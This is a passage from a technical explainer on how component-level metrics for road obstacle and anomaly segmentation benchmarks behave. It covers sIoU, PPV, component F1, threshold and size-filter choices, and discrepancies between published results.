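If the mask has five separate pieces of 150 pixels, all inside an obstacle of 1,000 pixels, P(k) is the union of the five pieces and sIoU is 750/1,000 = 0.75. Every piece has a PPV of 1, so none counts as false at any τ. The obstacle counts as found at ten of the eleven values of τ, but as missed at τ = 0.75, because the rule requires an sIoU strictly above τ. Component F1 is 10/11, or 0.91.

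The same five pieces show why PPV is a better test for false predictions than an overlap measure. Each piece has an ordinary IoU of 0.15 with the obstacle. Its adjusted IoU, as defined by Rottmann and colleagues, is 150/400 = 0.375, since 250 pixels of the obstacle remain uncovered. If adjusted IoU replaced PPV, all five pieces would count as false obstacles from τ = 0.40 upwards, although each lies entirely on a real object. Chan and colleagues give a real case of two predictions on one obstacle, where the adjustment raises the score of the larger piece from 78.97% to 81.69% and that of the smaller from 3.44% to 18.91%, which is still below the lowest τ.

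### Why component F1 is not the usual detection F1

*Beyond Pixel Overlap* (2026) divides any segmentation metric into five stages: representing the prediction, extracting the targets, matching them, computing a score and reporting it. Component F1 differs from the F1 score of object detection mainly at the matching stage. Object detection matches each prediction to at most one true object and each true object to at most one prediction. The benchmark instead tests each true component against all predictions that touch it, and each predicted component against all true components it touches, in two separate passes.

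The *3D Semantic Instance Benchmark*, which ranks methods for finding objects in 3D scans, follows the usual rule that extra predictions of the same true object count as false positives. The table compares the two ways of counting at a threshold of 0.50 for three small cases. In the first, 20 pixels of road separate two crates of 1,000 pixels each, and one patch covers both crates and the gap.

| Case | Component counting | One-to-one matching by IoU |
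|---|---|---|
| One patch over two crates | 2 found, 0 missed, 0 false; F1 = 1 | 0 found, 2 missed, 1 false; F1 = 0 |
| Obstacle covered by one piece of 800 pixels and four of 50 | 1 found, 0 missed, 0 false; F1 = 1 | 1 found, 0 missed, 4 false; F1 = 0.33 |
| Obstacle covered by five pieces of 150 pixels, 250 left out | 1 found, 0 missed, 0 false; F1 = 1 | 0 found, 1 missed, 5 false; F1 = 0 |

The crates narrowly fail the one-to-one test because the patch has an IoU of 1,000/2,020, or 0.495, with each of them. At τ = 0.45, the rule would match the patch to one crate and count the other as missed.

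The term F1 can therefore refer to different metrics. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), which presents a detector for several related tasks, uses component F1 for anomaly segmentation and also reports recognition quality, which it describes as an F1 score. Recognition quality is computed on individual objects and counts pairs of one predicted and one true segment whose IoU is above 0.5. The two metrics apply the same formula to different counts.

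Chan and colleagues argue that a car needs to know where the anomalous regions are more than how many objects they contain. This is convincing for braking or for steering around something, since a planner that avoids the patch over the two crates avoids both crates. The argument is weaker when the objects can move apart, as two sheep can. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object in *OoDIS* that sIoU groups anomalies together.

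Counting without one-to-one matching is also safer in practice because the true components don't always correspond to whole, separate objects. For example, the labels join two touching boxes into one component and split a cow behind a signpost. One-to-one matching would penalize a detector that outlined the boxes separately or drew the cow in one piece.

Under this rule, the scores do not reflect fragmentation. Five pieces on one obstacle score the same as a single piece with the same pixels, although a planner that tracks objects from frame to frame may handle the five pieces badly.

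### The three detectors again

In the invented example of the mattress (9,900 pixels) and the brick (100 pixels), Detector 1 misses the brick, so its sIoU is 1 for the mattress and 0 for the brick. Its only predicted component has a PPV of 1. Detector 2 has an sIoU of 0.95 for the mattress and 0.90 for the brick, but ten of its twelve predicted components have a PPV of 0. Detector 3 has an sIoU of 1 for both obstacles, and one of its three predicted components is a false patch.

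| | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Found, missed, false | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 |
| Detector 2 | 0.925 | 0.167 | 2, 0, 10 | 0.286 |
| Detector 3 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.8 |

Every sIoU and PPV value is either 0 or above 0.75, so the counts are the same for every τ and averaging over τ does not change the component F1.

Pixel F1, AUPRC and FPR95 all rank Detector 1 first, Detector 2 second and Detector 3 last. Component F1 ranks Detector 3 first, then Detector 1, then Detector 2. Detector 3 was the worst by pixel count because of its false patch of 2,000 pixels, but component F1 counts that patch as one error among three components. Missing the brick lowered Detector 1's pixel F1 by half a percentage point, but it now means missing one of two obstacles. Detector 2 ranks last because its 600 false pixels lie in ten separate spots.

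AUROC happens to rank the detectors in the same order as component F1, but it doesn't depend on which object the missed pixels belong to. If Detector 1 had found the brick and missed 100 pixels along the edge of the mattress instead, its AUROC would still be 0.995, while its component F1 would rise from 0.667 to 1.

Component F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on what a false patch touches. The next table shows the results of moving Detector 3's patch of 2,000 false pixels around the image, with everything else unchanged. Pixel F1 is 0.909 in all four rows.

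| The false patch touches | sIoU of mattress | sIoU of brick | Found, missed, false | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the mattress | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| neither obstacle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.8 |
| both obstacles | 0.83 | 0.05 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 |
| only the brick | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The patch doesn't change whether the mattress counts as detected at any τ in the range, but it makes the brick count as missed even though all 100 of the brick's pixels are in the mask. All 2,000 false pixels enter the denominator of every obstacle that the patch touches, however small the obstacle. The metric therefore tolerates a merged patch over obstacles of similar size, but a patch that joins a large obstacle to a small one across a stretch of road can make the small one count as missed. One-to-one matching would give the same four scores here, so the weakness comes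 from scoring connected components and has little to do with sIoU in particular.

The result in the first row may be right for driving, since a car that avoids the mattress has little need for its outline. The results in the last two rows are harder to defend. The detector reports something at the brick's position, and a car would probably react to it, but the brick counts as missed, just as it does for Detector 1, which reports nothing there.

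Pixel-level and component-level metrics can agree on a real test set. Laskar (2025) evaluated detectors on a new dataset and found that component F1 and pixel-level average precision were highly correlated, and suggested that this was because anomaly sizes in the dataset varied widely.

### Reading the columns of a results table

Results tables usually have three component-level columns. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reproduces the public SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard as of November 2023, where these columns are "sIoU gt", "PPV" and "mean F1". The "gt" means that sIoU is averaged over all ground-truth components, including those with an sIoU of 0. PPV is averaged over all predicted components, so the denominator of that average changes from one detector to the next.

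Component F1 cannot be calculated from mean sIoU and mean PPV. On the leaderboard, the detector ContMAV has a mean sIoU of 54.55, a mean PPV of 61.86 and a component F1 of 63.64, which is higher than both means. Another detector, cDNP, has values of 50.44, 29.04 and 28.12, so its component F1 is lower than both. The means reflect partial overlaps, whereas F1(τ) counts only whether each ground-truth component is found or missed and whether each predicted component is a false positive. Component F1 is therefore 1 if every component has an sIoU and a PPV of 0.80, and 0 if every component has 0.25 for both.

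Papers use the symbol F1* for two different metrics. Chan and colleagues use it for pixel F1 at the best score threshold, while *Mask2Anomaly* and *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) use it for the component version. On RoadObstacle21, Maximized Entropy scores 79.6 on the pixel metric and 54.2 on the component metric, so a reader who confuses them will misjudge the detector by a wide margin.

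Component F1 for the same method and dataset can differ between tables. For Maximized Entropy on RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues report a mean sIoU of 47.87 and a mean PPV of 62.64, which match the 47.9 and 62.6 reported by Chan and colleagues, but their component F1 is 48.51 instead of 54.2. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, mean sIoU and mean PPV also agree, but component F1 is 49.92 instead of 55.0. Since the averages match, the masks were presumably the same, and the difference probably comes from the values of τ or a detail of the counting.

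A gap of five or six points can change the order of neighbouring detectors. Anyone who adds a new detector to a published table should therefore recompute component F1 for at least one detector already in it and check that the result matches the published value. The benchmark's metric code is public, and *Segment Me If You Can*, a short online guide to the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, shows how to run the code on other datasets.

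## How the threshold and size filter change object scores

Component F1 is computed on a mask, but most detectors output a score map. To get objects from that map, an evaluator has to choose a score threshold δ and decide what to do with tiny patches. SegmentMeIfYouCan has a default for both, and these defaults can affect component F1 as much as the choice of detector.

### The benchmark's default mask

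The default threshold, δ*, is the one that gives the detector its highest pixel F1 on the test images. Each detector gets its own δ*, so detectors can use different score scales. The benchmark then deletes every predicted component smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 or 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21. Teams can skip both steps and submit their own masks, which Chan and colleagues encourage. The threshold and size filter do not affect AUPRC or FPR95.

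Choosing δ to maximise pixel F1 also affects object scores. Suppose a mask has a pixel F1 of F, and a lower δ would add m pixels, of which a are anomalous. Pixel F1 equals 2 · TP divided by the number of anomalous pixels plus the number of marked pixels, so the change adds 2a to the numerator and m to the denominator, and F rises only if a/m is greater than F/2. For a detector with F near 1, about half of the new pixels must be anomalous. Maximum softmax never exceeds 22.5% pixel F1 on RoadObstacle21, so its default mask can include batches of pixels of which only about one in nine is anomalous.

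The rule can also make a strong detector miss a small obstacle. Suppose that at some δ a detector marks exactly the 9,900 pixels of the mattress from the invented example. A lower δ would add the whole brick (100 pixels) and 300 pixels of road along the mattress's edge. Pixel F1 would fall from 0.995 to 0.985, so the benchmark keeps the higher δ and the mask omits the brick. Component F1 is then 0.667, instead of the 1 it would be at the lower δ.

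### How far the default is from the best threshold

Chan and colleagues varied δ for six methods and compared each method's highest component F1 with its value at δ*. For some methods, δ* was already the best choice, as with SynBoost on RoadObstacle21 and MC dropout on RoadAnomaly21. MC dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and scores the disagreement between runs. The largest gaps were 2.8 points for Maximized Entropy on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.1 points for maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21.

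The gap of 2.8 points hardly matters, because Maximized Entropy scores 34.5 there and the next method scores 12.9. The gap of 4.1 points matters more because it could change the ranking. Maximum softmax scores 6.9 at δ* but would score about 11.0 at its best threshold, which is 0.30 away from δ* (for the other methods, the distance is at most 0.05). That would put it above the default scores of image resynthesis (9.5), which compares the image with a rebuilt copy, and ODIN (10.0), which refines maximum softmax by slightly perturbing the input image. Those two methods might also score higher with a better threshold.

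Chan and colleagues conclude that δ* is a legitimate default, and that seems right for separating strong detectors from weak ones. But a difference of two or three points between detectors ranked next to each other in a table may come from the threshold rule.

### What deleting small patches does

The size filter has a much larger effect. Chan and colleagues computed component F1 with and without it:

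| | RoadObstacle21, with filter | RoadObstacle21, without | LostAndFound-NoKnown, with filter | LostAndFound-NoKnown, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized Entropy | 54.2 | 30.3 | 55.0 | 32.7 |
| SynBoost | 40.4 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Road inpainting | 40.2 | 9.3 | 56.9 | 25.2 |
| ODIN | 10.0 | 2.1 | 38.1 | 17.2 |
| Maximum softmax | 6.9 | 1.4 | 13.4 | 1.1 |

Deleting components smaller than 50 pixels (about 7 by 7) removes 600 false components from the Maximized Entropy masks on RoadObstacle21 at τ = 0.50, without changing the number of missed obstacles. This filter, which is not part of the detector, raises the component F1 by 24 points to 54.2.

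The size filter also changes how the methods rank. With the filter, road inpainting ranks first on LostAndFound-NoKnown, followed by Maximized Entropy and SynBoost. Without it, the order of these three is reversed. With the filter, SynBoost and road inpainting score almost the same on RoadObstacle21, but without it SynBoost scores twice as high as road inpainting.

The size filter favours detectors whose false alarms are mostly tiny regions. That is reasonable if the car's software would ignore such regions anyway, as most planners probably do in some form. It is less reasonable if the car needs to react to a distant obstacle that also appears tiny in the image.

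On RoadAnomaly21, by contrast, the filter barely changes most published scores. Maximized Entropy has 34.5 with the filter and 34.4 without, and SynBoost has 11.5 and 11.2. Only the ensemble of segmentation networks drops sharply without the filter, from 3.4 to 0.0, because its unfiltered masks contain about 1.5 million false components. These scores are weak evidence that false patches on RoadAnomaly21 are nearly always larger than 500 pixels, or that a 500-pixel filter is harmless, because the component counts behind them are inconsistent. A filter can only remove predicted components, so it cannot increase the number of false ones. Yet for the Mahalanobis method, which scores how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes, Chan and colleagues list 1,478 false components with the filter and 1,464 without it. For MC dropout, every number is identical in both settings. The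 two sets of results therefore cannot all come from the same masks, and some of the "unfiltered" masks may already have had their small components removed.

Fishyscapes LostAndFound shows the effect of the larger filter more clearly. Chan and colleagues evaluate its 100 validation images under the rules of the anomaly task, so the filter size should be 500 pixels. Without the filter, SynBoost's score falls from 38.0 to 13.3 and Maximized Entropy's from 30.0 to 6.9. The filter again helps a great deal overall, but it also deletes correct predictions. Without it, the mean sIoU over the true components rises from 27.9 to 35.3 for SynBoost and from 9.9 to 19.5 for ODIN, so about half of what ODIN covered on these obstacles was in patches that the filter deleted.

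### Obstacles smaller than the filter

Chan and colleagues say they based the filter sizes on the smallest true components, but both sizes are well above the actual minimums (18 pixels in RoadObstacle21 and 122 in RoadAnomaly21). Even if a detector reproduced the labels perfectly, the default filter would remove its smallest components, so its component F1 would be below 1.

A less precise mask can score better if it is large enough to survive the filter. A 50-pixel patch that covers the whole 18-pixel obstacle and 32 pixels of road has an sIoU of 18/50, or 0.36, so the obstacle counts as found at the three lowest values of τ and as missed at the other eight. On RoadAnomaly21, a 500-pixel patch over the 122-pixel anomaly has an sIoU of 0.244, just under the lowest τ. The default mask can only get credit for that anomaly if the patch also covers a neighbouring one, because sIoU does not penalise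 pixels on other true components.

### The three detectors with a filter

In the invented example, Detector 2's false spots cover 60 pixels each and its patch on the brick covers 90, while Detector 3's false patch covers 2,000. The table shows the component F1 of all three detectors at different filter sizes.

| Components deleted | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or under 50 pixels | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.8 |
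| under 75 pixels | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| under 500 pixels | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

The 50-pixel filter changes nothing because every patch is larger than that. A 75-pixel filter removes all ten of Detector 2's false spots and keeps its patch on the brick, so Detector 2 goes from last place to a perfect score. A 500-pixel filter removes the brick from the masks of Detectors 2 and 3. Detector 2 then has the same score as Detector 1, which did not detect the brick, and Detector 3 drops from first to last because its false patch is large enough to remain.

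The detectors are the same in every row. The best filter size for Detector 2 is larger than its false spots and smaller than its patch on the brick, and nobody can know that range without the labels.

A size filter also makes component F1 sensitive to fragmentation, which it otherwise ignores. The obstacle covered by five pieces of 150 pixels had a component F1 of 0.91, but a 200-pixel filter removes all five pieces and reduces component F1 to 0. One connected patch with the same total of 750 pixels would still score 0.91.

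### Choosing a threshold without the test labels

A vehicle cannot compute δ* because doing so requires labels for the images it is about to see. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter sizes also rely on knowledge of the true components.

The practice is common outside this benchmark. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose anomaly detectors on AnoVox, a set of simulated road scenes. It computed F1 at the threshold that maximises F1 on the test set, which it describes as typical for its field.

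Fitting δ* to the scored pixels inflates some detectors' results more than others. Because δ* is a single number fitted to all the scored pixels of RoadObstacle21, it does not overfit in the usual sense. In a car, however, δ has to be fixed before the road's effect on the scores is known. Component F1 at δ* therefore shows what a detector could do with a threshold chosen well for that particular set of roads, and leaves out the loss in performance from a badly chosen one.

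The benchmark publishes labels for two small validation sets, with 10 and 30 images, but Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them because they contain so few road surfaces and kinds of obstacle. Teams that submit their own masks cannot see the test labels, so their scores include the loss from choosing δ without them. The same column of a results table can also include detectors whose threshold the benchmark picked using those labels, which makes a small difference between the two kinds of entry hard to interpret.

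Varghese and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of δ*. Their score is one minus SAM 2's confidence that a pixel is road. Most values are close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold makes little difference. They then filter whole components, because they had found that filtering individual pixels can break components apart and lower the object-level scores. They delete components under 200 pixels, as well as components of 500 pixels or more that touch the bottom of the image, since these are usually the car's own bonnet. Finally, they estimate depth from the image and remove components at nearly the same depth as the surrounding road, such as manhole covers and painted markings.

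They say they did not tune the two size limits on the evaluation datasets, and they use the same limits on all five. This is closer to what a car could do than the benchmark's default, although someone who knows road images well already has a fair idea of how large obstacles usually are.

Their results after each step show how much the cleaning contributes:

| Component F1 after | SOS | Lost and Found |
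|---|---|---|
| thresholding at 0.5, within a slightly widened road area | 2.93 | 48.87 |
| removing the bonnet | 2.91 | 49.14 |
| removing components under 200 pixels | 23.02 | 48.89 |
| removing components at road depth | 33.65 | 49.58 |

The score map is the same in every row, so AUPRC on SOS is 93.34 throughout. Despite this high AUPRC, component F1 was about 3 until the size filter removed the detector's specks. On Lost and Found, the same filter slightly lowers component F1, perhaps because some of the obstacles there are under 200 pixels. Whether a filter helps depends on how the detector's noise compares in size with the obstacles in the test set.

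Another approach, described by Zhao (2024) in *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object*, turns the score map into prompts for a second model, a promptable segmentation model that outlines whole objects. Zhao reports that this removes the need to select a threshold and improves mean F1 by about 40% on average over the previous best methods. Some rule must still decide which parts of the score map become prompts, so the choice has probably moved to that step. The gain is also weak evidence that the underlying score map is better than its competitors.

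The simplest safeguard when comparing two score maps is to apply the same threshold rule and size filter to both, and to report component F1 with and without the filter. If the filter changes which map scores higher, the difference in F1 mostly reflects the filter.

### Why Maximized Entropy has both 54.2 and 48.51

The lower component F1 that Shoeb and colleagues list for Maximized Entropy on RoadObstacle21 comes from a different rule for false components, not from a different threshold or size filter. The benchmark paper exists in two versions with different rules, and the survey's figure matches the early one.

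| Component F1 | Early version | Later version | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized Entropy, RoadObstacle21 | 48.5 | 54.2 | 48.51 |
| SynBoost, RoadObstacle21 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 37.57 |
| Image resynthesis, RoadObstacle21 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 8.38 |
| Maximum softmax, RoadObstacle21 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.25 |
| Maximized Entropy, LostAndFound-NoKnown | 49.9 | 55.0 | 49.92 |

Maximized Entropy misses the same number of obstacles on RoadObstacle21 in both versions at each published τ, but the number of false components differs. At τ = 0.50, it has 250 in the early version and 158 in the later one. The early version applied τ to the adjusted IoU of each predicted component, whereas the later version applies it to PPV, so only the early rule can count correct pieces of a fragmented obstacle as false.

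Shoeb and colleagues define false components by PPV in their text, as does the online guide to SegmentMeIfYouCan, so 54.2 is the value that fits the definition. The old numbers also appear elsewhere. The later version of Chan and colleagues' paper still gives Maximized Entropy a score of 28.7 on all of RoadAnomaly21 in its breakdown by kind of anomaly, against 34.5 in the main results. Varghese and colleagues also use the early value for maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21, 6.3, but this doesn't change the outcome of their comparison because their own method scores 43.2.

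The choice of rule can affect how methods rank in the survey's RoadObstacle21 table. Five other entries, including PixOOD and DenseHybrid, have a component F1 between 48.51 and 54.2. If their values follow the PPV rule, Maximized Entropy belongs above all five. It is unclear which rule produced them, because the values for older methods in the same column do not follow the survey's printed definition.

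## Missed and false obstacles: what each metric registers

Results tables usually report AUPRC, FPR95, mean sIoU, mean PPV and component F1. None of these counts missed or false obstacles, but readers can estimate the number of each from the published results.

### What fits into the 5% allowance

A detector can miss 5% of the anomalous pixels without raising its FPR95, whether those pixels are the ragged edges of well-detected obstacles or whole obstacles. Detector 1 in the invented example has an FPR95 of 0 although it misses the brick, because the brick contains only 1% of the anomalous pixels. If the road held a mattress of 9,500 pixels and five bricks of 100 pixels each, a detector that marked exactly the mattress would miss five of the six obstacles and still have an FPR95 of 0 and an AUPRC of 0.95, but its component F1 would be 0.29.

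FPR95 lets a detector miss 5% of anomalous pixels, which on RoadObstacle21 is about 41,000 of 814,000. That is equivalent to 400 obstacles of 100 pixels each, and the dataset has only 388 obstacles, many of them larger. The largest obstacle alone has 77,435 pixels, almost twice the allowance. A detector can therefore probably miss dozens of small obstacles without changing FPR95, but if it gives the largest one the same low scores as clear road, FPR95 jumps towards 100%.

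A detector can also use up the 5% allowance for missed pixels without missing any obstacle entirely. An average obstacle in this set covers about 2,070 pixels. If it were square, its outermost ring of pixels would make up nearly 9% of its area, so masks one pixel too tight all around on every such obstacle would fall short of 95% recall.

A detector can have near-perfect pixel scores but mediocre object scores. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* reports an AUPRC of 93.3 and an FPR95 of 0.20 for its detector, Mask2Anomaly, on RoadObstacle21, but a mean sIoU of 61.4 out of 100. Part of this gap arises because the pixel and object metrics use masks at different score thresholds. Mean sIoU alone does not show whether the rest comes from missed obstacles or from poor outlines.

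### Small obstacles

To test the effect of size, Chan and colleagues sorted the ground-truth components of each test set by size and split them into eight groups. Each group has 32 components on RoadAnomaly21 and 46 on RoadObstacle21, except the group of the smallest components, which has 35 and 66. In both sets, mean sIoU rises with component size.

Lower sIoU on small obstacles doesn't by itself prove that detectors overlook them, since the same one-pixel outline error lowers the sIoU of a brick far more than that of a mattress. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted the obstacles on which a method had not marked a single pixel. The smallest obstacles were missed entirely most often, which they found more striking than the trend in sIoU. If they used the default masks, the size filter may have caused a few of these misses by deleting tiny correct patches.

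The paper also reports results on a dataset of small obstacles that other researchers recorded in India with a camera and a laser scanner. The average obstacle there covers 0.03% of the image, compared with 0.10% in RoadObstacle21. SynBoost was the best method on this dataset, but at τ = 0.25 it missed 1,009 of 1,203 obstacles (84%), compared with 133 of 388 (34%) on RoadObstacle21. The paper's text gives 1,100 misses, but only 1,009 fits the F1 of 14.9% in its table. The higher miss rate is due partly to the obstacles' size and partly to the many dark or blurred images.

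### Missed or badly outlined

The benchmark counts both unmarked and poorly outlined obstacles as missed, so the number of misses depends heavily on τ. The table gives this number for RoadObstacle21, out of 388 obstacles.

| Missed at | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized Entropy | 136 | 177 | 247 |
| SynBoost | 133 | 185 | 286 |
| Road inpainting | 79 | 131 | 240 |
| Embedding density | 145 | 244 | 370 |
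| Maximum softmax | 255 | 326 | 372 |

Maximized Entropy misses 35% of the obstacles at the first column's threshold and 64% at the last column's. The difference is 111 obstacles, and a car would probably have reacted to them, since all have an sIoU above 0.25.

The choice of τ also affects how methods compare. SynBoost misses slightly fewer obstacles than Maximized Entropy at τ = 0.25, but 39 more at 0.75. Embedding density is close to both at 0.25, but misses almost as many as maximum softmax at 0.75. Any reported number of missed obstacles should therefore include τ.

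Some of the 136 misses at τ = 0.25 may be obstacles that the detector partly found, with an sIoU of 0.10 or 0.20. Setting τ to 0 separates these from the obstacles it missed entirely. An obstacle then counts as found if the mask contains at least one of its pixels, and a predicted component counts as false only if it touches no obstacle. The benchmark's component F1 does not include τ = 0, because its average over τ starts at 0.25.

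In the invented example, the brick counts as missed for Detector 3 because a false patch touches it. The brick also counts as missed for Detector 1. At τ = 0, only Detector 1 misses it.

The any-pixel count is very lenient, however, because one marked pixel on an obstacle is enough, even if it belongs to a patch that covers half the road. A detector that marked the entire road in every image of RoadObstacle21 would miss no obstacles at τ = 0 and, because each of its patches touches an obstacle, would have no false components either. Its F1 at τ = 0 would therefore be 1. The any-pixel count is useful for finding what a detector overlooked, but only alongside a measure of how much clear road the mask covers.

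### From a false positive rate to false obstacles

FPR95 is a share of pixels, and RoadObstacle21 images have about 810,000 pixels of clear road on average, so each 0.1% of FPR95 is about 810 wrongly marked pixels per image. Recent detectors are well below 0.1%. *OoDDINO* (2025) combines RbA's scores with a framework that first looks for anomalous objects and then selects the anomalous pixels, and reports an FPR95 of 0.05%.

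| | FPR95 | Wrongly marked pixels per image | The same area as spots of 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO with RbA | 0.05 | 405 | 8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.20 | 1,620 | 32 |
| Maximized Entropy | 0.75 | 6,080 | 122 |
| SynBoost | 3.15 | 25,500 | 511 |

The last column is an upper limit, since the size filter would remove spots under 50 pixels. The lower limit is zero, because the false positives could all lie in halos around real obstacles. A halo two pixels wide around a square obstacle of average size has about 380 pixels, and an image in RoadObstacle21 has 1.2 obstacles on average, so halos alone would produce an FPR95 of about 0.05. OoDDINO's result is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to eight false obstacles per image.

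*OoDDINO* reports a tenfold improvement over plain RbA, from 0.5 to 0.05, but the survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists RbA at 0.08 on the same test set, presumably for a different variant. Compared with 0.08, the gain is about 240 pixels per image, which a slightly thinner halo could explain.

False positives near real objects can make up a large share of the total. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) evaluated a method based on stereo geometry on Lost and Found, at a setting with 5 false positives per frame. Ignoring those within 10 pixels of a true object left 0.5 per frame.

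Component counts measure false obstacles more directly. At τ = 0.50, Maximized Entropy has 158 false components in the 327 images of RoadObstacle21, or about 0.5 per image. The rate is 1.1 per image for SynBoost, 1.8 for road inpainting, 4.6 for maximum softmax and 34 for embedding density. These counts are from the filtered masks, and some of the components are loose patches that partly cover a real obstacle. But 151 of Maximized Entropy's 158 count as false even at τ = 0.25, so most are probably false obstacles in the ordinary sense.

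The average number of false obstacles per image doesn't show how they are spread across images. If each of the 158 components were in a different image, almost half of the images would have a false alarm. If they came in groups of ten, about 16 images, or 5%, would have one. The 2016 paper therefore reports both the share of frames with a false positive and the number of false positives per frame. The errors on RoadObstacle21 are probably uneven, because the component F1 of Maximized Entropy ranges from 88.7 on gravel to 30.6 on wet roads that reflect the sun. Chan and colleagues suspect that cracks and leaves also trigger false alarms.

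Some work on road debris reports a false positive rate for detections instead of the number of false obstacles per image, which doesn't require a definition of a true negative. *HazardNet* (2023) defines the rate as FP / (FP + TN). *MergeNet* (2018), which presents a network for small obstacles, uses the fraction of non-obstacle instances that the network wrongly detects as obstacles. Obstacles that are absent from a road can't be counted, so such a rate is meaningful only if the paper explains what it counted as a true negative, such as a frame without debris.

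### Why mean PPV favours silent detectors

Obstacles without any mark do not enter mean PPV, so a detector that rarely reports anything can have a high value.

The void classifier in Chan and colleagues' comparison adds an output for the "void" regions of Cityscapes and uses it as the anomaly score. Without the size filter, it has the highest mean PPV of the eleven methods on RoadObstacle21, at 42.8. At τ = 0.50, however, it finds only 4 of the 388 obstacles. Maximized Entropy has a lower mean PPV, 35.1, but finds 211. On the small validation set, the ensemble of segmentation networks has a mean PPV of 57.9 and SynBoost has 43.6, but the ensemble finds only 1 of the 45 obstacles and SynBoost finds 17.

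Part of maximum softmax's mean PPV of 62.2 on LostAndFound-NoKnown also comes from fragments, which have the same weight in the mean as complete outlines. Its masks contain 580 false components at τ = 0.25 and 644 at τ = 0.75. With so many low-PPV components, the mean can only reach 62.2 if at least 560 others have a PPV above 0.75. Only 8 obstacles have an sIoU above 0.75, so most of these high-PPV components must be fragments.

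### One loose mark, two errors

Suppose a detector marks a single patch of 5,000 pixels that completely contains an obstacle of 1,000 pixels. The obstacle's sIoU and the patch's PPV are both 1,000/5,000 = 0.20, which is below the lowest τ. At all eleven values of τ, the obstacle therefore counts as missed and the patch counts as a false positive, which is one more error than if the detector had marked nothing.

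The pixel metrics, by contrast, count all 1,000 obstacle pixels in the patch as found and its 4,000 road pixels once, as false positives.

A smaller patch can also score worse than no mark at all. Suppose the test set has one other obstacle, which the detector outlines perfectly. Component F1 is then 0.667 if the detector marks nothing on the 1,000-pixel obstacle and 0.5 with the 5,000-pixel patch. A 2,000-pixel patch has an sIoU and a PPV of 0.50, passes at five of the eleven values of τ and gives 0.727. In this test set, any patch of at least 2,500 pixels, two and a half times the size of the obstacle, gives a lower score than marking nothing.

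For a car that has to stop, the order should be reversed, because a loose mark in the right place still makes it brake. The penalty makes more sense for a car that has to steer around the obstacle, since an oversized patch may make a free lane look blocked.

### Two detectors with the same F1

SynBoost and road inpainting have almost the same component F1 on RoadObstacle21, 40.4 and 40.2. Their counts at τ = 0.50 show that they make different errors:

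| | Found | Missed | False | False per image | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 203 | 185 | 363 | 1.1 | 42.6% |
| Road inpainting | 257 | 131 | 586 | 1.8 | 41.8% |

Road inpainting finds 54 more obstacles and reports 223 more false ones, or about four for each extra find. F1 happens to treat this as nearly an even trade. With N true obstacles, the formula becomes

F1 = 2 · TP / (N + TP + FP)

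A detector that finds one more obstacle can also report up to 2/F1 − 1 more false ones without lowering its F1. That is 3.8 false obstacles at an F1 of 0.42, 1.5 at 0.8, and 39 at 0.05. The number depends on the detector's current F1, not on how much harm a missed or false obstacle would cause on the road.

To choose between the two detectors, an engineer needs to decide how many false obstacles to accept for each additional real obstacle detected. At walking speed in a car park, ten unnecessary stops may be acceptable for one more detected obstacle. On a motorway, where sudden braking endangers the traffic behind, they may not be. Published tables can support this decision only if they give the missed and false counts as well as F1.

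### Roads without obstacles

Nearly all images that a car records show no obstacle. Neither family of metrics measures how a detector behaves on those.

Most of the metrics have no meaningful value on a test set of clear roads. AUPRC and FPR95 are undefined because both depend on recall. Component F1 and mean PPV are 0 if the detector reports any obstacles, however many, and undefined if it reports none. Only the false positive rate at a fixed score threshold and the number of false obstacles per image remain meaningful.

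Images of clear road in a test set lower component F1 as well as pixel precision. Suppose RoadObstacle21 had nine clear images for every image with an obstacle, and detectors produced false obstacles at the same rate on both kinds. Maximized Entropy would then have 1,580 false components at τ = 0.50, and its F1 would fall from 55.7% to 19.4%. SynBoost and road inpainting, now nearly tied, would score 9.6% and 7.9%.

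The real rate on ordinary roads may be lower. RoadObstacle21 deliberately includes difficult surfaces, and according to the 2016 paper, Lost and Found was designed to highlight rare challenges such as unusual drawings on the road. But the main results leave out 85 further images that Chan and colleagues took at night and in snowstorms. Maximized Entropy's component F1 is 12.1 at night and 17.5 in snowstorms, compared with 54.2 on the main set.

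### Time

At 0.5 false obstacles per image, Maximized Entropy would produce about 12 per second with a camera that records 25 images per second. Many of these would be the same manhole cover or patch of wet road detected repeatedly. A car's software can ignore a false obstacle that appears in only one frame, but it can't easily dismiss one that persists. Single-image metrics count both kinds equally.

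The same applies to misses. A detector that overlooks one obstacle in all 18 frames of a LostAndFound-NoKnown sequence has 18 misses, as does one that overlooks 18 different obstacles for one frame each. But only the first would leave the car without any warning of an obstacle.

Varghese and colleagues report tracking scores for SOS, whose videos have labels on every eighth frame. Their main score, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true objects in all frames, where errors are missed objects, false objects and mix-ups between objects. It is negative when the errors outnumber the true objects.

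| On SOS | AUPRC | Component F1 | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 94.76 | 47.15 | 0.41 |
| Varghese and colleagues | 93.34 | 33.65 | −0.03 |
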